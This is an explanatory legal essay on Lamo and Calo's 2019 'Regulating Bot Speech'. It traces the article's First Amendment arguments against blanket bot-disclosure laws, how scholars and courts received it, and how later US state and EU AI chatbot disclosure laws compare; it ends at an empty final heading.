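# The reception of Lamo and Calo's "Regulating Bot Speech" and its bearing on later AI disclosure laws

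## What the article argued and the laws it addressed

*Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), by Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo, is a UCLA Law Review article about whether the government may require automated accounts to be identified as non-human. When it appeared, Lamo was a fellow at the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab and Calo taught law at the same university. A bot is software that communicates with people automatically, and a bot disclosure law requires whoever runs one to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Although such a law silences nobody, Lamo and Calo argued that it conflicts in easily missed ways with the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects free speech from the government.

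Legislatures have since passed many disclosure laws, including the EU's AI Act, a 2024 Utah statute and several state chatbot laws in 2025 and 2026. Scholars and advocates have drawn on the article in debates about such rules. Whether people cited it, whether it shaped any law and whether its warnings proved right are separate questions, and a statute can resemble its advice without having been influenced by it.

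### Bots in 2018 and the two bills

Most of the alarm about bots came from Twitter and the 2016 presidential election. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), an analysis for a hearing that April, gathered the figures then in circulation. Researchers had estimated that up to 15 percent of Twitter accounts, roughly 48 million, were bots. An Oxford University team had attributed close to 18 percent of Twitter traffic about the election to "highly automated" accounts, which it defined as those that posted about the subject at least 450 times during data collection (a threshold that a very active human could also cross). In May 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a telephone assistant that books tables and haircuts in a human-sounding voice, with "ums" and pauses. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had already urged in the New York Times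 that every AI system be required to disclose that it is not human.

California acted first, with State Senator Robert Hertzberg's SB 1001. Capitol Weekly reported that he called it the BOT Act, for "Bolstering Online Transparency". The early version covered any bot used to mislead Californians online, on any subject. It also required platforms with 50 million or more monthly US visitors to take reports of suspected bots and decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove them. According to an August 2019 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, that provision derived from the takedown system in US copyright law. The State Assembly's amendments of June 21, 2018 narrowed the bill to sales and elections, and the final text did not include the platform requirement.

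The governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) on September 28, 2018, and it took effect on July 1, 2019. Its elements are cumulative:

- There must be a bot, which the statute defines as an automated online account where "all or substantially all of the actions or ..." do not result from a person.
- Someone must use it to communicate or interact with a person in California online, intending to mislead that person "about its artificial identity".
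- The user's purpose must be "knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication", in order to encourage a commercial purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election.

SB 1001 prohibits a kind of deception and does not require every bot to identify itself. Disclosure is a complete defence if it is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people whom the bot addresses. On a literal reading, the law does not cover a bot that hides its nature while giving voters accurate information, though the Knight First Amendment Institute essay noted that the wording leaves unclear whether there is one intent requirement or two. The statute imposes no duty on online platforms' service providers and contains no penalty of its own. A later attempt to amend it, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

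Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced the federal Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act on June 25, 2018. Its long title, in the Congressional Record (2018), presented the bill as a defence of the public's First Amendment right "to receive news and information from disparate sources". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, would have written the central rule, requiring social media companies to make users disclose their bots. As the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected, the bill left the definition of a bot to the FTC and required platforms to remove the posts of users who failed to disclose. According to Feinstein's own summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Feinstein Bill Would Regulate Social Media Bots Designed to Influence U.S. Elections*, the bill would also have banned candidates and parties from using bots and limited their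 use by political action committees, corporations and unions. It died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act of 2018* (2018). Lamo and Calo described it as a possible "blanket" law (p. 991). That description fits the bill's subject matter, since the disclosure duty applied to bots on any topic, but the duty applied only to social media and would not have covered a telephone call from Duplex.

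Lamo and Calo posted the first draft of "Regulating Bot Speech" on the research site SSRN. A library catalogue dates that draft to July 16, 2018, more than three weeks after the California Assembly narrowed SB 1001. The published draft therefore cannot explain the law's narrower scope, the feature that most resembles their advice.

### The First Amendment tests

A court would have to decide whether software output counts as speech before asking what the Constitution allows. Lamo and Calo sided with the scholars who think it does, because a person is behind the program, even if that person cannot predict its next post, and because the First Amendment also protects an audience's right to receive information (pp. 1003–07).

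Lamo and Calo then classed a mandatory bot label as compelled speech, meaning speech that the government forces someone to make, because the operator has to state something he or she might have preferred to leave out (p. 1009). The Supreme Court has long been suspicious of compelled speech. It held that New Hampshire could not make drivers display the motto "Live Free or Die", and that California could not make a power company give space in its newsletter to groups campaigning for lower electricity use. But the government routinely compels speech in commerce, from nutrition labels to the manufacturer's address on a package, and how much it must prove depends on the type of speech.

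| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Factual disclosures in commerce | A reasonable relation to preventing consumer deception |
| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Restrictions on commercial speech generally | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Time, place or manner | Rules that disregard what the speaker is talking about | Narrow tailoring to a significant interest, with ample other channels left open |
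| Strict scrutiny | Burdens on core political speech, and most rules aimed at particular subjects | Narrow tailoring to a compelling interest |

*Zauderer*, a US Supreme Court decision that Lamo and Calo mistakenly credit to Ohio's supreme court (p. 1011), is the most lenient of these, but it has limits. A federal appeals court in Washington struck down graphic cigarette warnings, reasoning that they told people how to live. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that California could not make providers of pregnancy services give patients information about abortion. "This is a bot" is much closer to plain fact than either of those messages, so a label on sales bots is comparatively easy to defend.

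Supporters of a blanket disclosure law might defend it as a rule about the manner of speech, like New York City's control of the sound system at Central Park concerts, because it would require a label without limiting what a bot can say. Manner rules must be neutral as to content. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a rule singling out a subject fails this requirement even if it treats every opinion on the subject alike. The Court's example was a law banning sound trucks only for political speech. SB 1001 singles out sales and votes, so an official has to look at what a bot is talking about to know whether the law applies. California therefore cannot defend SB 1001 as a manner rule and has to justify it as compelled speech (p. 1018).

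A law covering all bots can be defended as a regulation of the manner of speech, but it has to fit every use of a bot. A narrower law fits better but loses that defence. The loss mostly affects the electoral half of a statute like California's, because the commercial half can still be defended under *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson*.

### Three objections to a blanket rule

Lamo and Calo examined a generic law, which no legislature had enacted, requiring every automated, socially interactive account to disclose that it is automated in all contexts (p. 1008). Their objections apply most strongly to Etzioni's proposal and the early version of SB 1001, and only partly to the statute that California passed.

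Lamo and Calo's first objection was that the disclosure requirement fit the harm poorly (pp. 1014–18). They saw little difficulty in commerce, where the FTC already makes paid "influencers" disclose who is paying them, and a bot label seemed to them "similarly reasonable". Foreign interference could justify labels on bots engaged in electioneering, but they doubted that anyone could define that category clearly, since the Supreme Court had just struck down Minnesota's ban on "political" clothing at polling places over that kind of vagueness. A blanket law would need a separate justification for each of the remaining uses of bots, which they called "a sort of Frankenstein's monster of government interests".

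Art is Lamo and Calo's main example of speech that a universal disclosure law would cover for no good reason. @MagicRealismBot posted outlines for magical-realist stories, and part of the pleasure was not knowing whether a person wrote them. A label would remove that uncertainty, and the artist has no other way to make a work that depends on it. Their more concrete example is research (pp. 1001–02). The political scientist Kevin Munger ran Twitter bots that posed as white or black men, with larger or smaller followings, and rebuked users who had posted a racist slur. Use of the slur fell most after a rebuke from an apparently white man with many followers. The experiment could hardly have worked if the accounts had identified themselves as bots. This is a strong argument against a universal rule, but it has little force against SB 1001, which is too limited to affect most artists and researchers.

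Bots do much of their damage in bulk, by padding a politician's following, pushing a fringe theory into the "trending" list or flooding a hashtag until nobody can use it. Lamo and Calo also argued that labelled bots could continue to do all of this, because a reader who spots one label does not see the aggregate. They repeated the point that summer in an opinion piece for BuzzFeed News. An example that the California Senate Judiciary Committee had discussed at length supports this argument. Devumi, a company with an estimated 3.5 million automated accounts, sold followers to celebrities, businesses and politicians, and an inflated follower count deceives people who never open the followers' profiles. However, Lamo and Calo based their objection on reasoning about how the harm works, and cited no trial in which anyone labelled bots and measured the effect.

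Their second objection is that enforcing a bot-labelling law could unmask human speakers, even though the label itself names nobody (pp. 1018–24). American law strongly protects anonymous speech, with narrow exceptions for the integrity of elections and for some stages of litigation. The Supreme Court struck down a ban on unsigned handbills in *Talley v. California* (1960) and one on unsigned campaign literature in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). If someone accuses an unlabelled account, say one that mocks a local politician, of being a bot, the prosecutor has to find out who or what runs it, and the obvious way is to make the platform hand over the operator's identity. An operator who turns out to be human will have lost anonymity without breaking any law.

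Lamo and Calo considered having a platform certify accounts as human without using real names, or having a trusted third party vouch for the speaker. Neither system existed, and no law required a prosecutor to accept either form of proof. They also conceded that the problem was mild at the time, because bots in 2018 conversed so badly that most people could show they were human just by chatting, though this would stop working as the software improved.

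The enacted version of SB 1001 dropped the 72-hour platform duty, which closed one path to unmasking but left the prosecutor's path open. Lamo and Calo observed that neither SB 1001 nor the federal bill gave an accused human any procedure for proving they were human (p. 1027). The version of the federal bill introduced in the House on September 26, 2019 did include a procedure. It would have required platforms to let a human user demonstrate compliance before, or immediately after, any action against the account (U.S. Congress, *Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act of 2019*, 2019). Nothing in the bill's text links that clause to the article.

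The last objection, about censorship (pp. 1024–25), is the most speculative, and Lamo and Calo admitted that it rests more on general principles of free speech online than on First Amendment doctrine. Once every bot carries a label, machine speech becomes easy to find and sort. Users could demand that platforms block all of it, and platforms might ban bots outright to avoid judging accusations. A foreign government could filter out bots that criticise it without having to work out which accounts are bots. An American court might find nothing to strike down, because private companies or foreign officials would be doing the blocking, even though an American mandate had made it possible.

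This is in some tension with the argument about scale. If labels make bots so easy to sort, a platform could leave labelled accounts out of its follower counts and trending lists, which would partly remedy the bulk harms. The two claims are consistent only if harmless operators comply and malicious ones do not. Noncompliance is plausible for a Russian influence operation, but less so for an American company or campaign with something to lose in court.

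### Recommendations and limits

The article closes with four recommendations to governments (pp. 1026–28). First, they should start with existing law, updated where necessary, when bots harass people, defraud the elderly or interfere with elections. While SB 1001 was still a bill, Calo gave an example in press remarks carried in Stanford CIS's *How Bots Could Hack Your Health*, saying that manufacturers' bots that pose as real people might already violate the FTC's rules on deceptive advertising. Second, any new law should name the category of bot, the context and the specific harm, and legislatures "might consider starting with regulation of commercial bots", where courts are most forgiving. Third, any disclosure law should let people show that they comply without giving up their anonymity, for instance through verification by a platform or a third party, or through penalties for false reports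 intended to silence someone. Fourth, governments should acknowledge the possible consequences of officially distinguishing bot speech from other speech.

In their BuzzFeed News piece, Lamo and Calo leaned further towards private remedies. They thought platforms might be better placed to act than the government, because the First Amendment doesn't bind platforms and platforms can see patterns across many accounts. Browser extensions and settings could filter out unwanted bots. The government's better role might be to hold platforms accountable for doing too little. Such filtering is close to what Lamo and Calo feared labels would lead to in "Regulating Bot Speech", but they distinguished between filtering made possible by a state mandate and filtering that was not.

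Lamo and Calo wrote that they did not deny the harms or oppose regulation, "including potentially through mandatory disclosure" (pp. 1025–26), though readers can easily take the article for a case against disclosure. They thought that narrow laws on marketing and electioneering would probably be constitutional on their face if they did not favour a viewpoint (p. 1018). They did not claim that SB 1001 was invalid or promise that a law following their advice would survive in court.

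"Regulating Bot Speech" is also narrower in scope than its title suggests. Lamo and Calo used "bots" to mean automated agents that start the communication, through posts, messages or telephone calls, and their analysis centred on "spontaneous communication with the public" (p. 993). A program that waits for a user to open it and ask a question was a marginal case. They allowed that disclosure laws might apply to assistants such as Siri and Alexa, but noted that no proposed legislation had yet addressed artificially intelligent assistants (footnote 17).

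## How scholars, advocates and courts have treated the argument

Jamie Lee Williams opposed California's bot bill, SB 1001, before it passed and later presented the enacted law as a possible model. She wrote the letter against the bill that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, issued in May 2018. When the Knight First Amendment Institute published her essay on bot labelling in August 2019, the law was in force and "Regulating Bot Speech" was available to cite.

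### Early views of the California law

Williams cited Lamo and Calo for the claim that universal labels would restrict artists, parodists and researchers whose work depends on not revealing what is behind an account. One of her own examples was a Twitter bot that mocked people who can't resist arguing, even with a machine. She also cited the article for the point that an interest in fair voting justifies labels only on bots that campaign. Some points in her essay that resemble the article's, including the complaint that lawmakers have trouble defining a bot, come from a piece Lamo wrote alone for Slate in August 2018.

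Williams went further than the article on definitions, arguing that a law that defines bots purely by automation would cover holiday auto-replies, scheduled tweets and the voice-to-text programs that some disabled people use to write. She thought the 2019 version of the federal bill had this flaw because it required the Federal Trade Commission to define automated software broadly, without also requiring it to keep the definition narrow. She also gave the censorship objection a more practical basis. Many platforms banned bots in their terms of service, so a compulsory label could get an account deleted even without a new filter. But Twitter, the source of most of the examples in this debate, generally allowed automated accounts, as Lamo and Calo noted.

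Williams concluded that SB 1001 "may provide a good template" for a narrow law. Her conclusion is compatible with Lamo and Calo's advice, but they differ on doctrine. Williams applied the test for rules about the time, place or manner of speech to bot-labelling laws, and thought California's would do well under it. Lamo and Calo thought California could not rely on that test. If they are right, a state that followed Williams's template would have to defend the electoral half of its law under a stricter standard than the one she applied.

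John Frank Weaver (2018), in *The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law*, was more favourable to the bill, although he started from a broader view of machine speech. He reads the First Amendment literally. Because it forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech" without specifying whose speech, he thinks it protects bots themselves, including their anonymity. On this reading, requiring a bot to carry a label is comparable to requiring a human speaker to give a name. Weaver still thought the amended bill would probably pass. By singling out sales and votes, the legislature had exposed it to a tougher test but also tied it to interests that courts take seriously, and the Supreme Court had already upheld disclosure rules for election advertising.

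Weaver was answering EFF's letter and did not cite Lamo and Calo. On anonymity, he replied that a programmer who wants to say something political can post it personally from an anonymous account. This addresses the bot's owner but not the human wrongly accused of being a bot, whom Lamo and Calo were worried about. Weaver also wanted to restore the platform duties that the legislature had cut, but with a deadline longer than 72 hours and suspension instead of removal, so that a real person could contact the platform and correct the mistake.

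Matthew Hines reached a similar verdict in *I Smell a Bot*, a Houston Law Review comment written after the law took effect. None of its 189 notes cites Lamo and Calo. Hines expected courts to apply a lenient standard and uphold SB 1001 on its face, though he allowed that it might fail when applied to particular kinds of bot. He argued mainly that the statute regulates a method of communication rather than the bot's opinions. It requires only "the puppet to acknowledge its strings, not point at the puppet master". He compared the statute with the rule that made cable companies carry local television stations, which the Supreme Court treated as content-neutral even though it interfered with the companies' choice of programmes.

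The comparison has a weakness, which Hines partly conceded, because California requires the label only for bots that talk about commerce or politics. Under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, that choice of subjects is enough to defeat a claim that the law is content-neutral. Even if the law isn't content-neutral, Hines thought it might survive strict scrutiny, since the Supreme Court has described disclosure as a less restrictive way to prevent deception in campaigns.

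To reduce the risk, Hines suggested dropping the electoral part of the statute and widening the commercial part to cover bots that deceive people to get clicks. Much fake political news exists to earn advertising money, so a commercial rule could cover it without mentioning politics. This is close to the advice in "Regulating Bot Speech" to begin with commercial bots. Hines also doubted that transparency alone would work for long and wanted to impose duties on social networks, which is closer to what Weaver asked for than to anything in "Regulating Bot Speech".

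Lamo and Calo also thought that narrow laws would probably survive, so none of these predictions refutes their argument. The disagreement is over how strictly a court would review such laws.

### The article and the legislative record

There is better evidence that EFF influenced SB 1001 than that Lamo and Calo did. Weaver dates EFF's letter to May 21, 2018, exactly a month before the Assembly narrowed the bill, and reports that EFF objected to compelled speech, the censorship of legitimate speech and the unmasking of the people behind bots. Lamo and Calo published much the same objections in draft that July. They thanked EFF "for their engagement with our work", so they were in contact, but the acknowledgement doesn't show who got which idea from whom. The dates also don't prove that the letter caused the amendments.

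Lamo and Calo also differ from Weaver on what the federal bill contained. They wrote that it gave an accused human no procedure for proving they were human. Weaver wrote that the Senate bill of June 2018 required platforms to create a process through which human users could show that they had complied with the bot policy. If Weaver is right, the similar clause in the 2019 House bill repeated an idea from a bill that predated the article's first public draft, so it can't have been a response to the article's criticism.

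Other writers worked on related problems, though they may not have drawn on Lamo and Calo. In *People v. Robots*, Stricke (2020) addressed SB 1001's lack of an enforcement clause. He proposed suing violators under California's unfair competition law and for fraudulent deceit, and examined how far the First Amendment limits subpoenas that would identify anonymous defendants. He expected commercial cases to be the easiest to win. In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley (2020) argued that no one has a good definition of robots or AI, and that laws written with one machine in mind end up covering other machines, and sometimes people. In Europe, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) wrote in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the draft "somewhat resolves" the unmasking objection by placing the duty on providers.

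### Generative AI and the question of coverage

American lawyers distinguish coverage (whether the First Amendment applies to something) from protection (how much regulation it then forbids). Lamo and Calo treated coverage as nearly settled and focused mostly on protection. Systems such as ChatGPT, which compose new text in answer to almost any request, have reopened the question of coverage.

The article's two main grounds for coverage were the human behind the program and the audience's right to receive information. Lamo and Calo supported them with precedent. The Supreme Court had extended full protection to video games, so the novelty of a medium was no obstacle, and speech doesn't have to be original, so a bot that only repeats other people's words can qualify. One of their examples of output that no programmer had planned was Tay, the Microsoft Twitter bot that began posting Nazi abuse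 within hours of meeting the public. On the audience's side they cited *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American academics asserted a right to hear a foreign Marxist whom the government had refused a visa. (The academics lost, which suggests that a right to listen can be weaker than a right to speak.)

*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib 2024) is the most direct attack on this part of the article. Peter Salib, who teaches law in Houston and advises the Center for AI Safety, wants laws that stop AI systems from producing dangerous material to survive constitutional challenge. He cites Lamo and Calo as leading proponents of the view that a machine's output is its creator's speech. He accepts that this may have been correct for the bots of 2019, because someone who builds a bot to spread praise of Donald Trump, for example, has chosen a message and works to keep the bot on it.

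In Salib's view, the makers of a large language model want a system that can express practically anything, including ideas they have never had and opinions they reject. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers presumably have nothing to say. Salib also argues that nobody writes the numerical weights that determine a model's answers. The model acquires them in training from hundreds of billions of words, and people can't interpret the weights well enough to predict what it will say. Salib doesn't think the user is the speaker either, because people generally consult a chatbot to get something they have not already thought of. And a company can't claim the output as its own speech if none of the people in it can, because its speech rights derive from theirs.

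Salib attributes to Lamo and Calo a firmer position on future AI than their text supports. They wrote that greater distance between a human creator and the final output should not reduce coverage. But they also described, without rejecting it, an exception proposed by the law professor Stuart Benjamin for machines so independent that no human directs their substantive message. Salib argues that generative AI falls within that exception. He partly accepts the article's other argument, which is based on the audience's interests. He agrees that people have a constitutional interest in receiving AI output and in using AI as a tool for their own speech, but says courts should protect those interests less strictly. His argument therefore removes one basis for Lamo and Calo's position on chatbots and weakens the other, but does not affect their analysis of ordinary Twitter bots.

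Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) concluded in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* that the Constitution probably protects AI output because of the rights of those who would receive it, whether or not the AI company has speech rights. They compared AI output to the speech of foreign governments and of the long-dead. This reasoning supports the constitutional coverage Lamo and Calo wanted for bot speech, but makes it harder to object to laws that require labels. If machine speech is protected for listeners' benefit, a law that gives them more information "may fit well with that protection", and Volokh and his co-authors suggested that some disclosure requirements could be constitutional for this reason.

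The same reasoning would still partly support the bot artist, because more information isn't always in the audience's interest. A reader who enjoys not knowing whether a person wrote @MagicRealismBot's stories loses something when a label appears. The reasoning would offer less support for Kevin Munger's experiment on racist abuse, where the people receiving the messages had no interest in being fooled.

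David Atkinson and colleagues argued in 2025 that a generative model has no intentions, that without intention there is no speech, and that users therefore have no right to receive the output as speech. A court that agreed would reject both grounds that "Regulating Bot Speech" gives for First Amendment coverage of chatbots.

### Whether the label is speech

Even if Salib or Atkinson were entirely right, the compelled-speech objection would remain, because a label is a statement in words that the law makes a company deliver. As Lamo and Calo reported, two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the government could require graphic warnings on cigarette packets, but both treated the question as one about free speech. Although a cigarette is not speech, its manufacturer could bring a free speech case because the government wanted to put a message on the product.

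A chatbot company could likewise object to having to announce "this is an AI" without showing that its model's conversation is speech. That objection may not succeed, because the statement is factual, the company is usually selling something, and courts are most lenient with factual disclosures in commerce. The American Enterprise Institute's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* takes a broad view of AI speech and still expects most disclosure mandates to face intermediate rather than strict scrutiny. It expects laws that dictate what a chatbot may say, such as bans on messages that encourage self-harm, to fare much worse. The compelled-speech objection is therefore available whether or not a chatbot's output counts as speech, but it is weakest against the commercial labels that Lamo and Calo themselves found reasonable.

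Politics is a harder case, because generative AI can now do the work of the 2016 bots with far less human direction. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* poses a hypothetical in which Stephen Thaler, the computer scientist who sought copyright for an image made by his "Creativity Machine", tells the machine to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI". The system then picks the targets, writes thousands of attack messages, tests them on the public and posts whatever spreads best. In the hypothetical, a state bans autonomous electioneering and Thaler sues.

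Under Lamo and Calo's account, Thaler has a good claim to coverage because his distance from the messages makes no difference. Salib's argument is less decisive here than for a general-purpose chatbot because Thaler chose the messages' political purpose, much as the owner of a pro-Trump bot did, even though he didn't write them. A law that only required the machine to identify itself would be easier to defend than the imagined ban, but it would still burden a political campaign.

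### Rulings in Florida and California

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida considered the coverage question. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the company had not adequately explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

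The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. It is one trial judge's provisional view, and the case concerned liability for a death, not a disclosure label. Still, the "rough consensus" that Lamo and Calo described in 2019 was not enough for the defendants to win on this issue in a motion to dismiss.

In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Christopher Kohls challenged AB 2839, a 2024 California law that restricted deceptive election material and required a label on parody. He had made a parody campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law. The label had to be as large as the largest other text in the video, and he found that in Kohls's case it would fill the screen and obscure the parody. He left in force a disclosure rule for audio-only recordings. In August 2025 he held that AB 2839 violated the First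 Amendment.

The ruling supports Lamo and Calo's concern for creative work. It also gives reason to doubt the assumption, which Weaver and Hines tended to make, that courts will treat election labels on new technology like the familiar notice of who paid for an advertisement. It is weaker evidence about SB 1001, because Kohls was a human speaker using AI as a tool and his label would have described the video, not the speaker's identity. SB 1001 also prescribes no type size and applies only to people who set out to deceive.

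## Which chatbots later laws cover and whether disclosure works

Most American disclosure laws since 2024 come fairly close to Lamo and Calo's advice to name the kind of bot, the setting and the harm. But they mostly cover chatbots, which users have usually chosen to open, whereas "Regulating Bot Speech" dealt with accounts that approach strangers. Chatbot users often know already that they are talking to a bot, so a label may not help them much.

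### What the laws require

| Law | Who must disclose | What triggers the duty | When | Main exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, general law (2024, amended 2025) | Sellers and licensed professionals | Sellers: a clear question from the consumer. Professionals: a high-risk interaction | Sellers: when asked. Professionals: at the start | Safe harbour if the AI identifies itself at the outset and throughout | Up to $2,500 per violation |
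| Utah, mental health chatbots (2025) | Suppliers | Any use | Before first access, after a seven-day absence, and when asked | Scripted exercises; tools that only connect people with human therapists | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Maine (2025) | Anyone using a chatbot in trade with consumers | A reasonable consumer may be misled | No set time | None beyond the trigger | Remedies under the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act |
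| New York, companions (2025) | Operators | Any use | At the start (at most once a day), then every three hours | Customer service and some other business bots | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, companions (SB 243, 2025) | Operators | A reasonable person would be misled, or the operator knows the user is a minor | Adults: no set time. Known minors: every three hours, until a 2026 amendment takes effect | Customer service bots, limited video game characters, some voice assistants | Private suits for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater |
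| California, customer service (AB 1609, 2026) | Businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue | A reasonable person is likely to be misled | No set time, but in the medium of the conversation | Hospitals' healthcare communications, credit reporting agencies, some utility services | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 per further violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers | The system is meant to interact directly with people | By the first interaction | Obvious cases; some systems authorised for law enforcement | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

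Utah's general law requires the least of businesses. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), usually called SB 149, made a business disclose that its chatbot was not human only if the customer asked. Only people in licensed occupations had to give notice at the outset, though Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025), a law firm's client alert, describes the original rule as a duty to notify everyone at the outset. The 2025 amendments, now in the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), narrowed both duties. The customer's question must now be "clear and unambiguous", and professionals must give notice only in high-risk interactions, such as those that collect health data or give legal advice.

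A duty to answer truthfully when asked is among the least burdensome forms of compelled speech. But it does not help a customer who is completely fooled, because that customer has no reason to ask.

Utah is stricter about chatbots that resemble therapists. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), enacted as HB 452, covers chatbots that hold conversations like those a person would have with a licensed therapist, if the supplier presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or a reasonable person would believe it can. This is the kind of drafting Lamo and Calo recommended, since it specifies the machine and the setting, and the risk is easy to infer, though nothing in the text suggests that the drafters had read their paper.

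The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Ensure Transparency in Consumer Transactions Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers any trade with consumers in which a chatbot might pass for a person. Its commercial rule is broader than that of California's 2018 bot law, SB 1001, because it applies regardless of what the business intended. According to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone was misled or injured.

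California's customer service law first applied to anyone operating a customer service chatbot available in the state, but legislators later confined it to very large businesses, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis for a June hearing, describes such chatbots as "increasingly prevalent, and everybody hates them". Besides deception, legislators were worried that customers were wasting time on machines that couldn't solve their problems, which a label alone would not have fixed. The law therefore also requires a good-faith effort to put customers who ask for a human in touch with one within 15 minutes, or to give them an appointment within one business day. This makes the label more useful, because customers who learn that the agent is a machine can ask for a person instead.

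Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act is the broadest rule in the table. It has applied since August 2, 2026, and covers AI systems meant to interact directly with people, whatever the subject. Providers must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious in the circumstances to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect." The Act also requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 50. A broad reading of "obvious" in those guidelines would exempt most well-known chatbots, while a strict one would exempt few. The EU rule is much closer than Utah's or Maine's to the general duty that Lamo and Calo opposed, though the exception removes some of the pointless labels they worried about. Their constitutional objections don't apply in Europe, but it still matters whether the disclosure rule fits the problem it addresses.

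### The twelve companion laws

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve state laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

All twelve laws require disclosure, but the timing varies from a notice at the outset to repeated or permanent reminders. Washington's law is the strictest because it requires providers to stop a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user, while several other states forbid this only with minors.

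The laws also define chatbots differently. Most cover chatbots that have human-like features and keep up a relationship over several conversations. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska instead cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which on its face includes general-purpose assistants as well as companion bots. Every state except Hawaii exempts bots used for business purposes or other narrow functions. These exemptions do much of the narrowing that Lamo and Calo wanted the definition to do. A legislature that defines chatbots broadly and then lists exemptions has to anticipate every harmless use.

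These rules can also change quickly, as they have in Colorado. The state's attorney general proposed rules under the companion law on August 11, 2026, months before the law takes effect. The two law firms disagreed about the scope of the disclosure duty in Colorado's earlier and wider AI Act, passed in 2024. DLA Piper read it as limited to high-risk systems, such as those used in decisions about jobs or housing, while Cooley thought it covered chatbots whether or not they were high-risk. The legislature postponed that act to June 30, 2026 and then changed it again, so both firms were interpreting an earlier version.

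California's SB 1119, which the governor signed on September 10, 2026, deletes SB 243's separate duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder. A new duty to remind children periodically starts on July 1, 2027, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The bill sets no start date for the deletion, and most California laws take effect on January 1. Companies may therefore owe children no regular reminder for six months, although they must still notify anyone the chatbot would mislead.

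More laws are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Michigan's SB 760, which was still pending, had passed one chamber. The tracker's chart lists that bill's limits on content for minors and on emotionally human-like systems, but no regular disclosure duty. Early in the year, Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) had described the same shift from requiring disclosure to restricting what chatbots may do. For example, a New York bill would have stopped chatbots from using personal pronouns with minors.

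### Three chatbots under these laws

If a shop's website had a sales assistant chatbot called Sophie, with a photograph of a smiling woman, Maine would require a notice. Utah would require one only if a customer asked clearly. In California, a chain with more than $500 million in revenue would have to disclose under AB 1609, while a small shop would mainly be subject to SB 1001, which applies only if the shop intended to deceive. The EU would require Sophie's provider to build in a notice, even if the shop didn't want one. Most of these duties would probably no longer apply if the shop renamed the assistant ShopBot and gave it a picture of a robot.

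The Federal Trade Commission may have authority over Sophie anyway. DLA Piper notes that the federal ban on deceptive business practices already calls for disclosure when a chatbot's presence is unexpected and likely to affect what the customer does. That fits Lamo and Calo's advice to start with existing law, and it suggests that some of the new commercial statutes may add little. They are probably most useful where they don't require a prosecutor to prove that the deception mattered to the customer's decision.

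Companion chatbots that play a devoted partner face the strictest disclosure duties, although their users are the least likely to be fooled. New York requires a notice at the start and every three hours, even if the app's name includes "AI". Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), by contrast, an adult is owed a notice only if a reasonable person would think the companion was human, so an app that plainly advertises artificial partners might never have to give one. Article 50(1) would require disclosure by the first interaction unless the companion was obviously an AI, and doesn't prescribe repeated reminders. Utah's mental health law would apply only if the companion also seemed to offer therapy.

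The last case is an art account that publishes strange little stories and won't reveal whether a person writes them. None of the American laws in the table requires it to carry a label, provided it sells nothing and doesn't act as anyone's companion. Nor does SB 1001. Under Article 50(1), an account that only publishes probably isn't interacting directly with anyone. If it replies to readers, the provider would have to make sure that they knew, and the exception for obvious cases would be no help to a work that depends on doubt. (Article 50 has separate rules for published AI content.)

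So the American laws have mostly avoided the excessive breadth that Lamo and Calo warned about. The closest call was in California.

### SB 1001's later record

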